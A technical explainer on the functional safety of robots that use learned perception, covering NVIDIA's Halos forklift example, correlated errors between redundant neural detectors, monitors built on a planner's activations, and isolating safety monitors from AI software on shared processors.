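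Two further programs check the inputs. The Safety AI Monitor (SAIM) checks the cameras, and the Perception Container Monitor checks whether the perception software is running and producing valid data.

The setup guide recommends the same camera model, settings and type of connection for every camera, because this keeps delays predictable and makes the results easier to combine. It also introduces common causes of failure at the first stage, since one firmware error, or one weakness in dim light, can affect every view at once.

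Fusion can also reduce safety. According to NVIDIA's technical article on the launch, events must meet a high confidence threshold before they reach the Safety Decision Maker, and the software discards events that arrive late. This prevents false stops, but if the same threshold applies to a person entering the zone, a faint glimpse of a worker from a single camera may never reach the decision stage. Integrators can change these settings, and should set a lower threshold for events that report a person than for those that report a clear area.

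### A missed worker can mute the forklift's own sensors

In the trailer example, a forklift's onboard sensors can mistake trailer walls and cargo for obstacles, so the forklift crawls or stops. The Safety Decision Maker therefore mutes the forklift's onboard safety function when the software finds nobody nearby, in addition to adding a layer of protection.

According to NVIDIA's *Integration Guide*, the program mutes the safety function if the forklift is in the trailer, the count of people in the trailer is zero and nobody is in the restricted zone. The program adds one to the count when someone crosses the virtual line inwards and subtracts one when someone crosses outwards. If two workers walk in side by side and the networks detect only one, the count returns to zero when either of them leaves. The software can then switch off the onboard sensors that might have detected the worker still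 inside.

The usual practice for muting is stricter. *Configuration and programming*, a manual for ABB's AC500-S safety controllers, repeats the IEC 61496-1:2004 requirement that at least two independent, hard-wired signals must start the muting. If the signals conflict, muting must not occur. In the forklift example, the events come from a single perception system, although several cameras may feed it. A designer could add a second source that does not depend on video, such as a light barrier at the trailer door.

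The evidence for the example is still preliminary. TÜV Rheinland, a testing company, inspected it as a safety concept, a design review that does not certify a finished installation. NVIDIA's *Release Notes* describe version 1.2.1 as early access and warn against using some features in production. *Known Limitations* adds that the example supports only one forklift at a time, because the software may not reliably match commands to the right forklift when two are in the area. *Safety Decision Maker (SDM)* leaves the decision logic to whoever installs the system, so the installer must also make that part of the safety argument.

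### Faults that the Safety AI Monitor can and cannot catch

NVIDIA's *Safety AI Monitor (SAIM)* describes a monitor that reads the same video streams as the person detector but checks image quality. In a learning mode, SAIM records each camera's normal brightness, contrast, sharpness, detail and colour. In operation, it compares live video with that record and marks the camera as invalid if the image stays outside its normal range. Each camera starts as invalid and becomes valid only after a run of healthy frames.

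| Fault | Effect on the video | Can SAIM catch it? |
|---|---|---|
| Object on the lens, fog or loss of focus | Detail and sharpness drop | Yes |
| Failed lamp or wrong exposure | Brightness or contrast shifts | Yes |
| Lost stream or many missing packets | Frames stop or break up | Yes |
| Stack of pallets hides part of the floor | Small change | Only if it shifts the measurements enough |
| Camera repeats an old, healthy frame | Image quality stays normal | Not from image quality alone |
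| Worker in a posture the detector does not recognise | Normal image | No |
| Virtual line drawn in the wrong place | Normal image | No |

The benefit therefore depends on why the detector misses people. In the earlier example with invented numbers, 5 per cent of the planner's errors came from images in which the monitor missed half the people, and the accident rate was 2.6 × 10⁻⁴ per hour. Suppose a check like SAIM flags nine in ten of those images and the robot stops each time. The monitor's miss rate on demands falls from 0.026 to about 0.0035, and the accident rate falls to 3.5 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, about 7.5 times lower. A flagging rate that high is plausible if low sun washes out the images. If the difficult images instead show crouching workers in good light, the check flags none of them and the accident rate doesn't change.

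If low sun falls on the camera during the learning period, when SAIM records its reference, the software may accept glare as normal. If nobody records the reference at that time of day, SAIM may reject the camera every sunny afternoon, which is safer but may tempt staff to turn the check off.

According to NVIDIA's launch article, the forklift returns to its onboard protection when a camera's view degrades. The *Integration Guide* calls for the Safety Decision Maker to discard data from an invalid camera, but its list of faults that lock the system in a safe state includes the failure of all the sensors, not of one. An installer should therefore cover each camera in turn and confirm that the forklift's own safety function comes back. If the hardware accelerator that SAIM needs is unavailable, *Known Limitations* advises running the system with SAIM disabled. A real installation should not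 allow muting without this camera check.

Delays add to the exposure. SAIM reports a change only after the condition has lasted for some time, so that its verdict doesn't flicker. A heartbeat message confirms every two seconds that the link to the Safety Decision Maker works. A walking person covers 3.2 metres in that time, so the heartbeat can reveal a dead link but is too slow to provide the fast reaction in the ISO 13855 formula.

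### Agility's human detection

Agility Robotics, an American maker of humanoid robots, is the first company to use Halos for Robotics. Its earlier Digit robots had to work behind physical barriers. Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026) reports that the new Digit 5 uses AI algorithms and new sensors to detect people nearby, and can respond by stopping or sitting down. Sitting down avoids the fall that would happen if a legged robot cut power to its motors while standing.

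NVIDIA's launch article states that Agility is building IGX Thor, NVIDIA's industrial computing module, and the Halos software into its system for detecting people. TecnoAndroid's *Digit 5 di Agility Robotics si accovaccia per evitare gli urti* quotes Agility's chief technology officer, Pras Velagapudi, who calls the module the heart of the product's computing. He describes the sensors only as a few different vision-based types. techAU's *Agility Robotics lifts the cage* reports that a separate safety controller triggers the robot's response when someone comes too close.

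These accounts do not show whether Digit's planner and its human detection share cameras or a processor. If they share cameras, Digit has the weakness of layout B, even with a separate controller. A buyer should ask Agility for the equivalent of the dependency inventory.

Agility has not announced a finished certification in these accounts, and Velagapudi said in September that the company was still building its safety case. Before independent certification, Agility will take Digit's safety software and AI components through NVIDIA's Halos AI Systems Inspection Lab, which checks them against IEC 61508, ISO 13849 and ISO/IEC TR 5469. Quartz (2026) reports that bodies including TÜV Rheinland and UL Solutions accept the lab's work as part of their process, and the American accreditation body ANAB has accredited the lab. But NVIDIA both owns the lab and supplies the module, so the later independent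 certificate would be stronger evidence.

A module's hardware rating does not show that the network running on it will recognise a worker. NVIDIA rates IGX Thor's safety island as capable of SIL 3, but NVIDIA's *Robotics Safety* refers readers to the certification documents for the configurations that each assessment covers.

Agility is also adding protection from outside the robot. *Agility Robotics Wants To Make 500 Humanoid Robots Safe, Not Just One* (Koetsier, 2026) describes a partnership with FORT Robotics, whose products include a pendant that lets a person stop a robot remotely. An external layer adds a dependency on communication with the robot. Agility Robotics' *Built for the Real World* reports that one of the company's earlier designs used a safety controller outside the robot, and the robot fell when communication failed.

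### Rules for learned person detection

ISO 10218 is the main safety standard for industrial robots. Texas Instruments (2022) summarises the requirement in the earlier edition as PL d with Category 3, or SIL 2 with enough redundancy that a single fault does not disable the safety function. The 2025 edition states required levels for individual safety functions and includes the rules for keeping a distance between people and moving robots. Under this edition, a learned detector must reach the level required for the function it serves, as any other detector must. A separate standard for legged robots, ISO 25785-1, is still in committee.

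ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report, addresses AI directly but contains guidance and no requirements. It classifies AI by role, and a network that makes decisions within a safety function has the most demanding one. A planner outside the safety function can still affect it indirectly, for example by raising the number of demands on it, and this role has its own category. The report also sorts AI technology into three classes. Existing functional safety standards suffice for Class I, Class II needs additional methods, and no adequate methods are known for Class III. A designer who wants to rely on a learned person detector has to argue that it belongs in Class II and name the additional methods, which could include conventional software that supervises the network.

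The technical specification ISO/IEC TS 22440 is meant to turn this guidance into requirements. According to NVIDIA's launch article from June, the specification is upcoming and NVIDIA convenes the work on it. NVIDIA's experience is useful, but the company also sells hardware for learned safety functions, so it has an interest in how strict the requirements are.

In the European Union, Regulation 2023/1230 replaces the Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027. Its Annex I lists products that need a stricter assessment. Conventional devices that detect people are in Part B, so manufacturers can assess them themselves if they follow harmonised standards that cover the relevant requirements. Safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches" are in Part A, which always requires assessment by an outside body.

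The dispute is about what "self-evolving" means. A manufacturer can argue that a network with fixed weights does not evolve after release, while an assessor can reply that the network learned its behaviour instead of following rules a person wrote. Regular retraining weakens the manufacturer's argument. Designers should check the current text for amendments and ask an assessment body early. The question may soon matter for Digit, because techAU reports that Agility plans to sell it in the EU and expects early access to begin in the first half of 2027.

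### When to reuse the cameras

The best argument for reusing the planner's cameras is coverage. They can capture a worker's whole body, including a hand that reaches over the scan plane, and software can tell a person from a pallet, whereas a scanner stops the robot for both. This matters for safety as well as productivity because operators have a reason to mute sensors that stop a machine for every wall, as with the forklift in the trailer. Reusing cameras already on the robot also adds no weight and takes up no extra space.

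The argument for a separate rated sensor is that it avoids most of the shared faults in the dependency inventory. Its detection probability also comes from tests under a published standard. A team that reuses the planner's cameras must produce comparable evidence itself and may have to repeat much of that work after retraining.

For the warehouse arm, the separate sensor should trigger the stop that the designer relies on. A scanner protects people near the base, but the arm needs an additional safeguard, such as a rated 3D camera or limits on its speed and force. The planner can still slow the robot early when its cameras detect a person further away, which reduces how often the safety stop is needed. The designer need not claim any risk reduction for this.

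Letting the planner use data from a safety-rated sensor is less risky than letting a safety function depend on the planner's cameras. Many safety scanners can send their distance measurements to the planner while their safety outputs go directly to the safety controller. If the scanner detects a fault in itself, the robot stops, whatever the planner does with the missing data. The designer must make sure that the planner can read the measurements but cannot change the scanner's settings or protective fields.

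## Judging whether two learned perception systems will miss the same person

A safety monitor that shares the planner's cameras can still run its own neural network on the images. The accident rate then depends on how many of the planner's misses that network catches. Software engineers faced the same question with N-version programming, in which separate teams each write a program from the same specification and the system acts on the majority output.

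### Knight and Leveson's 27 programs

Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested this method's assumption that separately written programs fail independently. Nine students at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California at Irvine each wrote a program that read simulated radar reflections and decided whether to launch an interceptor. The researchers told the students not to discuss the project with each other. Each program had to pass a different set of 200 random tests, because a common set would have filtered out common faults. The researchers then ran all 27 programs on a million further cases and compared the results with those of a trusted 28th program.

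Of the 27 programs, 23 succeeded on more than 99.9 per cent of the million cases, including six that never failed. If the programs had failed independently at their individual rates, two or more would have failed together on about 126 cases. Two or more actually failed together on 1,255 cases, and on two of those, eight failed at once.

The students had not copied each other, since every common fault in the preliminary analysis involved programs from both universities. Some parts of the problem were easy to get wrong. For example, three points lie on a straight line if the angle they form is either 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer checked only one of these cases. This fault made one program fail in 231 tests and another fail in 37 of the same tests.

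Algirdas Avizienis and some of his former students objected that a more rigorous development process would have removed most of the faults. Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that no experiment had shown this, and that a NASA study of 20 programs, developed by a method close to the critics' own, had also rejected the hypothesis that programs fail independently. The critics also noted that identical faults were rare in their programs. But two programs can fail on the same input because of different faults in unrelated parts of the code, so a count of identical faults is a poor measure of how often programs fail together. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) concluded that minor differences in the development environment would do little to prevent such failures.

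Voting still reduced failures: according to Knight and Leveson's reply, a single program failed on average 700 times per million cases, and a majority vote among three failed 40 times. This 18-fold improvement is somewhat better than the tenfold figure that Littlewood and colleagues give, but if the programs had failed independently, the vote would have failed about once per million cases.

The apparent benefit of voting depends on the measure. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) compares the reliability gained by voting with the gain expected if failures were independent. The 1986 programs would score about 94 per cent on such a measure, because voting removed 660 of the 699 failures per million that it should have removed under independence. For a safety function, the remaining failures matter more, and there were about 40 times as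 many as independence predicts.

### Networks trained on the same or separate data

Some images are harder than others for all neural networks, even though the networks have no programmers to misread a specification. Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated Driving Performance?*, trained pairs of small networks to recognise handwritten letters and to sort small photographs into ten categories. The networks in a pair could share or differ in their training data, architecture and initialiser (the method of setting the starting weights).

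Two networks with the same architecture, initialiser and training data, but different random numbers during training, made errors with a correlation of 0.71 on letters and 0.73 on photographs. Changing the architecture or the initialiser moved these figures by no more than 0.01. Training the two networks on separate halves of the data lowered the correlation to about 0.58 on letters and 0.65 on photographs. At a correlation of 0.71, one network is wrong on about three-quarters of the images that the other gets wrong, and at 0.58 on about three-fifths.

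But the separately trained networks were also less accurate. Despite their lower correlation, the share of images that both got wrong stayed at about 6.5 per cent for letters and rose from about 22 to 26 per cent for photographs. These shares are calculated from the networks' accuracy using the correlation formula. A team that wants different training data for its monitor should therefore collect new images rather than divide the ones it has.

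Adding more networks did not eliminate shared errors. In one test on images of letters, five networks were each wrong on about 9 per cent of images, and all five were wrong on about 4 per cent. If their errors had been independent, all five would have been wrong on fewer than one image in 100,000. Training two networks with a penalty for shared errors raised their combined accuracy by almost one percentage point, from about 93.5 per cent. A much stronger penalty brought the correlation between the two networks below 0.3 but cut their average accuracy from 91 to 72 per cent.

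When Gottschalk and colleagues sorted the images into eight groups by the networks' combined uncertainty, the correlation was highest in the most confident group, at between 0.99 and 1, and was between 0.23 and 0.45 in the least confident. Confident errors are rare, and wrong labels in the test set may account for some of them. Even so, a robot that consults a second network only when the first is unsure will not catch errors that both make confidently.

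Agreement between two networks is weak evidence that both are right. In 1986, Knight and Leveson described proposals to test critical software by running two versions and treating matching outputs as correct. Robot developers would repeat this mistake if they used agreement between two detectors to label recordings from their robots. If both detectors miss a crouching worker, the recording goes into the test set labelled as an empty aisle.

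It is also hard to prove that a correlation is low. If the planner's and monitor's detectors each miss one person in 1,000, joint misses come close to the independent rate only when the correlation is about 0.001 or less. By Gottschalk and colleagues' formula, showing with 95 per cent confidence that the correlation is this low takes around three million labelled encounters, about as many as it would take to show directly that the pair misses fewer than one person in a million. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* similarly argues that, for conventional software, experiments cannot justify an assumption of independence at very low failure rates.

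### Different detectors on the same scene

The architectures in Gottschalk and colleagues' paired tests differed by a single layer, so their result may not apply to detectors with fundamentally different designs. Nagao and Machida (2026) compared such detectors in *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*. They studied N-version machine learning, which runs several models, or one model on several images, and combines the results. They drove a simulated car through a town in CARLA, the simulator Terrosi and colleagues also used, and tested seven detectors on 2,000 images from each of five cameras at the front of the car.

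For each image, they calculated the share of objects that every version got wrong, either by missing a real object or by reporting one that was not there. The table starts with YOLOv8n, a small and widely used detector that was wrong on 19.4 per cent of objects by itself. The last column is estimated from how often both versions were wrong and how often at least one was, assuming that the two are equally accurate.

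| Added to YOLOv8n | Both wrong | Estimated correlation of errors |
|---|---|---|
| Same detector, camera 30 cm to the side | 15.5% | 0.75 |
| YOLOv5n, an older detector of the same family | 15.6% | 0.71 |
| SSD | 15.3% | 0.64 |
| RT-DETR | 9.6% | 0.41 |
| FCOS | 7.8% | 0.33 |

Using a different detector on the same image helped more than using the same detector on an image taken 30 centimetres away. A single detector needed five cameras to reach the figure that YOLOv8n and RT-DETR reached together with one. Similar detectors added little. Three YOLO versions were all wrong on 13.1 per cent of objects, while in any pair that included RT-DETR or FCOS, both detectors were wrong on less than 10 per cent.

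Different designs usually make different errors, but SSD covered hardly more of YOLOv8n's errors than another YOLO did. Even so, SSD and FCOS made the best pair, with both wrong on 7.1 per cent of objects. Across the 21 possible pairs, the estimated correlation runs from 0.68 to 0.72 within the YOLO family and from 0.20 to 0.64 elsewhere. A designer therefore has to measure the particular pair and can't infer its diversity just from knowing which architectures it combines.

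These figures assume that the system uses the right answer whenever either detector is right. A monitor can achieve this for missed people by stopping the robot if either detector reports a person, but the robot then also stops for both detectors' false alarms. Requiring both to report a person before stopping would lose this benefit, because at least one of YOLOv8n and RT-DETR was wrong on 27 per cent of objects. Some older two-version systems also entered a safe state when their versions disagreed. Knight and Leveson mention a Swedish railway system that turned its signals red when its two programs gave different results.

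Nagao and Machida pooled people with other objects, and the error rates in their study were far higher than a safety function could tolerate, so the same correlations may not hold when errors are rare. If they did, adding a second network would cut the rate of missed people by a factor of about 1/ρ, which is 1.4 at a correlation ρ of 0.7 and 5 at 0.2. Even the best pair would fall short of the factor of ten that IEC 61511 allows for a protection function in the control system.

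### Planners and monitors built on the same pretrained model

Many learned planners are vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written or spoken instruction into robot motion. Developers usually build them from networks that others have trained on large collections of images and text. OpenVLA, an open model with 7 billion parameters, takes its visual features from two published networks, DINOv2 and SigLIP (Mahato and Ren, 2026, *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*). A person detector built on either network would have its own final layers but share part of the planner's vision.

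The closest measurements come from models that answer questions. *Hidden Clones* (2026) compared 17 vision-language models and found that their errors had an average correlation of 0.67 within a family and 0.53 across families. It estimated that the 17 models together were worth fewer than three independent voters. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models were both wrong on one benchmark, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on average. The figure was 97 per cent for a vision-language model and a language model related to the one it was built on. Models from the same developer, or with the same base architecture, agreed more often on wrong answers.

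Shared ancestry does not explain all of the overlap. *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models* (2025) found positive correlations between the errors of every pair of models it tested on the same tables, images or texts. Even people and networks share some mistakes. *LAION-C* (2025), a benchmark of distorted images, measured agreement between the two at 0.15 to 0.45, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement.

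None of these studies measured how often a robot's planner and its monitor miss the same person, or tested a monitor built on the planner's own pretrained network. Using different pretrained networks for the planner and monitor is a sensible precaution, but its benefit for detecting people is unknown.

### Fog, glare, darkness and unusual postures

These studies also do not report shared misses separately for fog, glare, darkness or unusual postures. A second network cannot detect a worker whom low sun or darkness has removed from the image, so those cases call for another sensor. It may detect a worker crouching in good light if its training images included crouching people.

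A deliberate attack can also defeat both networks, because an image altered to fool one often fools others trained for the same task.

A different sensor has its own weaknesses. *Common Corruption Robustness of Point Cloud Detectors* (2022) tested neural networks that detect cars and people in lidar data. Corrupted data reduced the share of cars they detected at every distance. Pedestrian detectors that were more accurate on clean data tended to have larger errors on corrupted data. The laser scanner in layout C avoids part of this problem because it does not use a learned detector.

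### Ranking the forms of diversity

The table ranks the ways in which a monitor's perception can differ from the planner's, with the most useful first.

| Difference | Measured correlation of errors | Where researchers measured it |
|---|---|---|
| Physical sensing principle | Not measured | None of these studies |
| Camera facing from another direction | About 0.25 | Handwritten digits in 3D |
| Design of the detector | 0.20 to 0.64 (estimated) | Simulated streets |
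| Training set | 0.57 to 0.66 | Letters and small photographs |
| Camera 30 cm away | 0.75 (estimated) | Simulated streets |
| Random seed or initialiser | 0.71 to 0.74 | Letters and small photographs |

The figures come from different tasks, so small gaps between rows mean little. A different physical principle ranks first based on reasoning alone, because every other row leaves the monitor dependent on a camera. A different seed ranks last because it adds only the chance differences between two training runs. The order of detector design and training set could change, because none of these studies varied both with realistic detectors.

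The two camera rows differ enough to guide a design. Gottschalk and colleagues showed five networks the same three-dimensional digit, each from a different angle, and the networks' errors had an average correlation of about 0.25. All five were still wrong together on about 3 per cent of digits, roughly 30 times the share expected under independence. Nagao and Machida's cameras sat side by side and faced the same way. On the warehouse arm, a ceiling camera is therefore likely to reduce shared misses more than another camera on the robot's mast.

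If the monitor must use the planner's images, the best-supported choice is a detector of a different design, trained on newly collected images that include the postures the planner handles badly.

### Monitors that read the planner's internal features

Some monitors, like the one in the earlier cup-task example, have no perception of their own and use the planner's internal activations. Mahato and Ren tested this approach on OpenVLA in simulated manipulation tasks. They ran 100 episodes with normal images and 100 with a black rectangle covering part of each image. The rectangle cut the success rate from 57 to 17 per cent.

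A simple classifier was then fitted to the activations in one layer of the network to recognise the steps just before a failure. Within the failed episodes, it scored a step shortly before failure higher than an earlier step about 97 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. A monitor that checked whether OpenVLA's actions changed when the image shifted slightly did no better than guessing.

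The classifier had been fitted to camera images that were partly covered, and its score fell from 97 to 69 per cent when Mahato and Ren shifted the image instead. They also used the same tasks, starting positions and random seed for fitting and testing, so even the 97 per cent is not evidence that the monitor would work in new episodes. With the alarm threshold set on normal runs, the monitor raised 3.3 warnings per episode on those runs. At that rate, a warehouse arm doing 60 such tasks an hour would give about 200 warnings an hour with nothing wrong with its images.

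A monitor that reads the planner's activations shares its cameras, visual network and processor, along with any gaps in that network's training. If the network produces nearly the same activations for a crouching worker as for a stack of boxes, the monitor receives nearly the same input for both, and if the activations are identical, no classifier can separate them.

The same limit applies to out-of-distribution detectors that use the planner's features. These detectors flag inputs that look unlike the training data. They may flag a covered lens or a washed-out image, because these produce unusual activations. But a crouching worker whom the planner mistakes for boxes produces familiar features, so the detector does not flag the worker and can let the robot drive towards them. Mahato and Ren also note that an unusual input may be harmless. The detector can therefore stop the robot for a new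 poster on the wall.

*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* points out that a warning about uncertainty is effective only if something downstream acts on it. In layout C, the robot can slow down whenever the planner's monitor raises a warning, while the scanner and its controller keep full authority to stop the robot. The designer would then count any benefit as fewer planner errors, measured with the warnings switched on.

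## Running the safety monitor and AI software on one processor

If the planner and the monitor run on the same processor, as they do in layout A of the warehouse arm, they can fail together even when their detectors have different blind spots. Designers who want to keep one computer usually add a hypervisor, software that divides a computer into several virtual ones, each with its own operating system. The planner runs in one of these partitions and the monitor in another, but both still use the same chip.

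### Freedom from interference in memory, timing and communication

Freedom from interference means that a fault in less critical software cannot make safety software fail. Part 6 of ISO 26262, on software, sorts the possible interference into three groups:

- Memory: the planner overwrites the monitor's data or code.
- Timing and execution: the planner occupies the processor, or holds a resource that the monitor is waiting for, so the monitor runs late or not at all.
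- Exchange of information: a message reaches the monitor late, twice, in the wrong order or with errors, or never arrives.

Annex F of IEC 61508-3 covers software elements that share one computer. For spatial independence, it suggests techniques such as hardware memory protection. For temporal independence, it suggests fixed time slots, strict priorities and time limits that stop a program if it overruns. An operating system or hypervisor that provides the separation also counts as safety-related software.

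The annex is informative and remains so in the 2025 draft of the third edition. When software elements have different integrity levels, the binding text of the 2010 edition requires developers to show either that the elements are independent in both space and time or that any violation of independence is controlled. The second option matters for timing because a timer that stops the robot when the monitor is late can control a violation that the designer cannot prevent.

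A planner usually needs Linux because most AI software and graphics drivers are written for it. In a presentation on qualifying Linux for safety use, NVIDIA (2025) explained that faulty code in the kernel (the core of the operating system) can write to the memory of every process and to the registers that control hardware, including the interrupt controller. NVIDIA considers analysis and testing alone insufficient to rule this out at strict integrity levels. The case for spatial independence is therefore weak when the monitor runs as an ordinary Linux program beside the planner, much as it did in Safe-ROS.

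### Linux and QNX under NVIDIA's hypervisor

Halos Core, the base layer of the Halos software for the IGX Thor module, comes in two configurations. One runs only Linux on the main processor cores. The other adds NVIDIA's hypervisor, which runs Linux for the AI software and QNX for safety functions. QNX is a real-time operating system, built to run urgent tasks within a known time. NVIDIA says the second configuration strengthens the partitioning for uses that need higher safety integrity.

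Address translation keeps the partitions out of each other's memory. When a program reads or writes, its operating system translates the program's address into one that the operating system treats as physical. The hypervisor then translates that address using tables that the operating system cannot change. A faulty Linux driver can write to any address available to Linux, but none of those addresses maps to QNX's memory.

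A graphics processor (GPU), camera interface or network card needs separate protection because it can write to memory without going through the processor cores. A system memory management unit (SMMU) checks these requests against similar tables. Without one, a Linux driver could instruct the GPU to overwrite the safety monitor's memory. NVIDIA lists SMMUs for the processor cores and the GPU among IGX Thor's features, along with firewalls on the chip's internal network.

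The hypervisor also assigns partitions to cores. IGX Thor has 14 main cores, so a designer could reserve two for QNX and leave twelve for Linux. If the partitions must share a core, the hypervisor can give each one fixed time slots. Suppose the monitor gets 2 milliseconds in every 10 and one check takes 6 milliseconds of computing. If an image arrives just as a slot closes, the check needs the next three slots and finishes 30 milliseconds later. That delay is longer than on a reserved core, but a heavier planner workload cannot lengthen it by taking processor time from the monitor.

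A watchdog is a timer that catches software that stops running. The software must reset the timer regularly, and a late reset triggers a response such as a restart or a stop. NVIDIA's *Foundation Virtualization Stack*, which documents an earlier automotive release, describes a system-wide watchdog service in a privileged partition, with clients elsewhere. IGX Thor also has a watchdog for programs that run too long on the GPU.

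Halos Core was developed from DriveOS, NVIDIA's operating system for cars, and is certified to automotive safety standards. However, NVIDIA's *Virtualization Concepts*, a guide to DriveOS on the older Orin chip, states that users can run QNX or Linux but not both. Running both on IGX Thor was still in early access at launch, so a designer should check that the certificate covers it.

### Hardware that the partitions still share

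Partitioning divides memory and processor cores, but many other parts of the chip serve both sides.

| Shared part | How the planner can affect the monitor | Possible defence |
|---|---|---|
| Last-level cache (fast memory shared by the cores) | Its data pushes out the monitor's | Cache partitioning; a monitor small enough for its core's private cache |
| Main memory | Its requests delay the monitor's | Limits on memory traffic |
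| Interconnect (the chip's internal network) | Camera and GPU data crowd the same links | Priorities for safety traffic, if the chip offers them |
| GPU | The monitor's work waits for the planner's to finish | A monitor that does not need the GPU |
| Power | The chip lowers its clock speeds at the power limit | A fixed power mode with spare capacity |
| Temperature | GPU heat slows the processor cores | A temperature limit that triggers a stop |

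Main memory is especially hard to divide on robot computers. Chips such as Orin and Thor connect the processor cores and the GPU to the same memory. A neural network reads most of its weights from this memory each time it runs, so a large planner can generate far more memory traffic than the monitor.

### Slowdowns beside neural networks

Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Ripple*, measured this effect on NVIDIA's DGX Spark, a small desktop computer with the same nominal memory bandwidth as Thor, 273 gigabytes per second. They ran four tasks on the processor cores, including updating a map of nearby obstacles and estimating distances from two camera images. The tasks took 1.7 to 2.5 times as long when a language model generated text on the GPU. The same tasks did not slow down on a server whose GPU had its own memory.

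Further tests suggested that the delay came from the memory itself. The average time for one memory access rose from 126 to 284 nanoseconds when the GPU was also reading. The rate of cache misses hardly changed, and a loop that did only arithmetic ran at the same speed, so neither lost cache space nor a slower clock explained the delay. A processor thread that could read 30 gigabytes per second by itself read only 6.6 gigabytes per second while the language model was running.

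Hypervisors of the kind described above would not remove this delay, because software running on separate cores with separate address tables still shares one memory. The slowdown may differ on Thor, which has different processor cores, and Zhang and Ma did not use a hypervisor. A designer should therefore measure the slowdown on the robot instead of assuming it is 2.5.

Putting the monitor's detector on the GPU adds another source of delay, even if the monitor has its own compute units there. *PairSight* (2026) divided a GPU's compute units between two neural networks and measured how much individual operations slowed down. Operations limited by arithmetic ran at nearly normal speed, but memory-heavy operations took anywhere from slightly longer to more than twice as long, depending on what the other network was doing.

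A simpler monitor is less vulnerable to interference from other software on the processor. In Zhang and Ma's tests, the obstacle map moved about 1.1 gigabytes of data per cycle, while a drone control task moved at most 2 megabytes, and the set of tasks that moved less data was somewhat less vulnerable. A monitor that compares a laser scanner's readings with a distance limit could fit in its core's private cache and rarely use main memory. A single colour image of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels takes up 6.2 megabytes, too large for any core's private cache on Orin. The scanner in layout C therefore makes the monitor's timing easier to protect, and also keeps faults in the planner's cameras from affecting the monitor.

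### Cache partitioning and limits on memory traffic

Pradhan, Ottaviano and colleagues (2025), in *Arm DynamIQ Shared Unit and Real-Time*, tested whether partitioning the cache protects a program from slowdowns caused by programs on other cores. They ran image-processing programs on one core while a program designed to stress the cache and memory ran on another. Partitioning reduced the slowdown in many tests on two Rockchip chips.

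Cache partitioning helped less on Orin, where the image-processing program ran slower with a quarter or half of its cluster's cache than with the cache undivided. Orin has three clusters of four cores. Each cluster has its own cache, and all three share a further one. Pradhan and colleagues attribute the poor result to the cache shared by all three clusters, which they could not partition. Moving the interfering program to another cluster worked much better, leaving minimal slowdown. A designer can do the same by giving the safety partition a whole cluster, which uses a third of Orin's cores.

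Automatic optimisations can also make a cache partition ineffective. Some cores send long runs of writes to memory without going through the cache. With this optimisation on, an image-processing program on one Rockchip chip ran up to 6.2 times slower without partitioning and 6.1 times slower with three-quarters of the cache reserved for it. With the optimisation off, the slowdowns fell to 2.2 and 1.7 times.

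All the interference in these tests came from CPU cores. Using separate clusters on Orin may not help when a GPU runs a large planner, because the GPU's traffic competes with the monitor's at the memory, not in the cache.

The remaining option is to limit the GPU's traffic directly, which Zhang and Ma found difficult. Their computer had no way to measure or cap each side's memory bandwidth. Arm's MPAM hardware feature is designed to do this, but the computer's firmware did not enable it. Running the GPU at less than half its clock speed shortened the typical task time by only 7 per cent but halved the language model's speed.

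Pausing the neural networks whenever a critical task ran also failed, because each network first finished its current pass. A pass took about 70 milliseconds for the language model and 285 for a camera image, longer than the tasks' deadlines of 45 to 70 milliseconds. The worst-affected task missed about 85 per cent of its deadlines.

Zhang and Ma's scheduler, Ripple, divides each pass into pieces that last a few milliseconds. It measures how late each task finishes, estimates how much GPU traffic the task can tolerate and releases only that much work. It kept missed deadlines within a target of 2 per cent in all the workloads tested. When extra memory-heavy programs started, one task missed about 1 per cent of its deadlines with Ripple adapting to the change, compared with 60 to 67 per cent without adaptation.

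Two per cent of checks running late is far too many for a safety function. A monitor that checks ten times a second would run late about once every five seconds. Stopping the robot at each late check would make the arm useless, but ignoring late checks would leave the designer unable to state the monitor's reaction time. Ripple can reduce how often the planner delays the monitor, but it runs as ordinary software alongside the AI programs it controls, so the safety argument must rest on something else.

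### A delay of 200 milliseconds in metres

A monitor that takes 133 milliseconds when it runs alone would take about 333 milliseconds if it slowed down by a factor of 2.5. A person walking at 1.6 metres per second covers 0.32 metres in the extra 200 milliseconds. If the robot is also moving towards them at 1.5 metres per second, it travels another 0.30 metres before it starts to brake.

The delay raises the warehouse robot's protective distance from the 2.68 metres calculated earlier to 3.30 metres, which may be more than the aisle allows. If the designer keeps the original distance and the same braking force, the robot's top speed must fall from 1.5 to about 0.96 metres per second. Software engineers might see the delay as a minor performance problem, but if nobody measures it, the robot can stop too late.

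### The Sant'Anna group's two partitioned controllers

Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2026) built this kind of system at the Sant'Anna School in Pisa and describe it in *The use of the Simplex architecture to enhance safety*. A Simplex architecture lets an untrusted controller drive a machine while a monitor checks it and can switch to a simpler controller. They put the neural network in a Linux partition and the monitor and simple controller in a safety partition. The hypervisor, CLARE, can also partition the cache and reserve memory bandwidth. Some of the researchers work for the company that develops CLARE.

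The first test machine was an inverted pendulum, a pole that a motor must keep upright. The safety partition had one core and a small real-time operating system, and only that partition could read the sensors or drive the motor. Every 2 milliseconds, the monitor checked whether the simple controller could still recover the pole from its current state. It also checked that the neural network's commands were arriving on time. When someone pushed the pole, the monitor switched to the simple controller, which steadied the pole.

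The control loop had to finish within 4,000 microseconds, and the longest measured time was 3,976. The measurements covered only 10,000 samples, or 40 seconds of operation, and a longer run could easily include a slower loop. The pendulum's safety does not depend on this margin, because the monitor switches controllers when a command is late.

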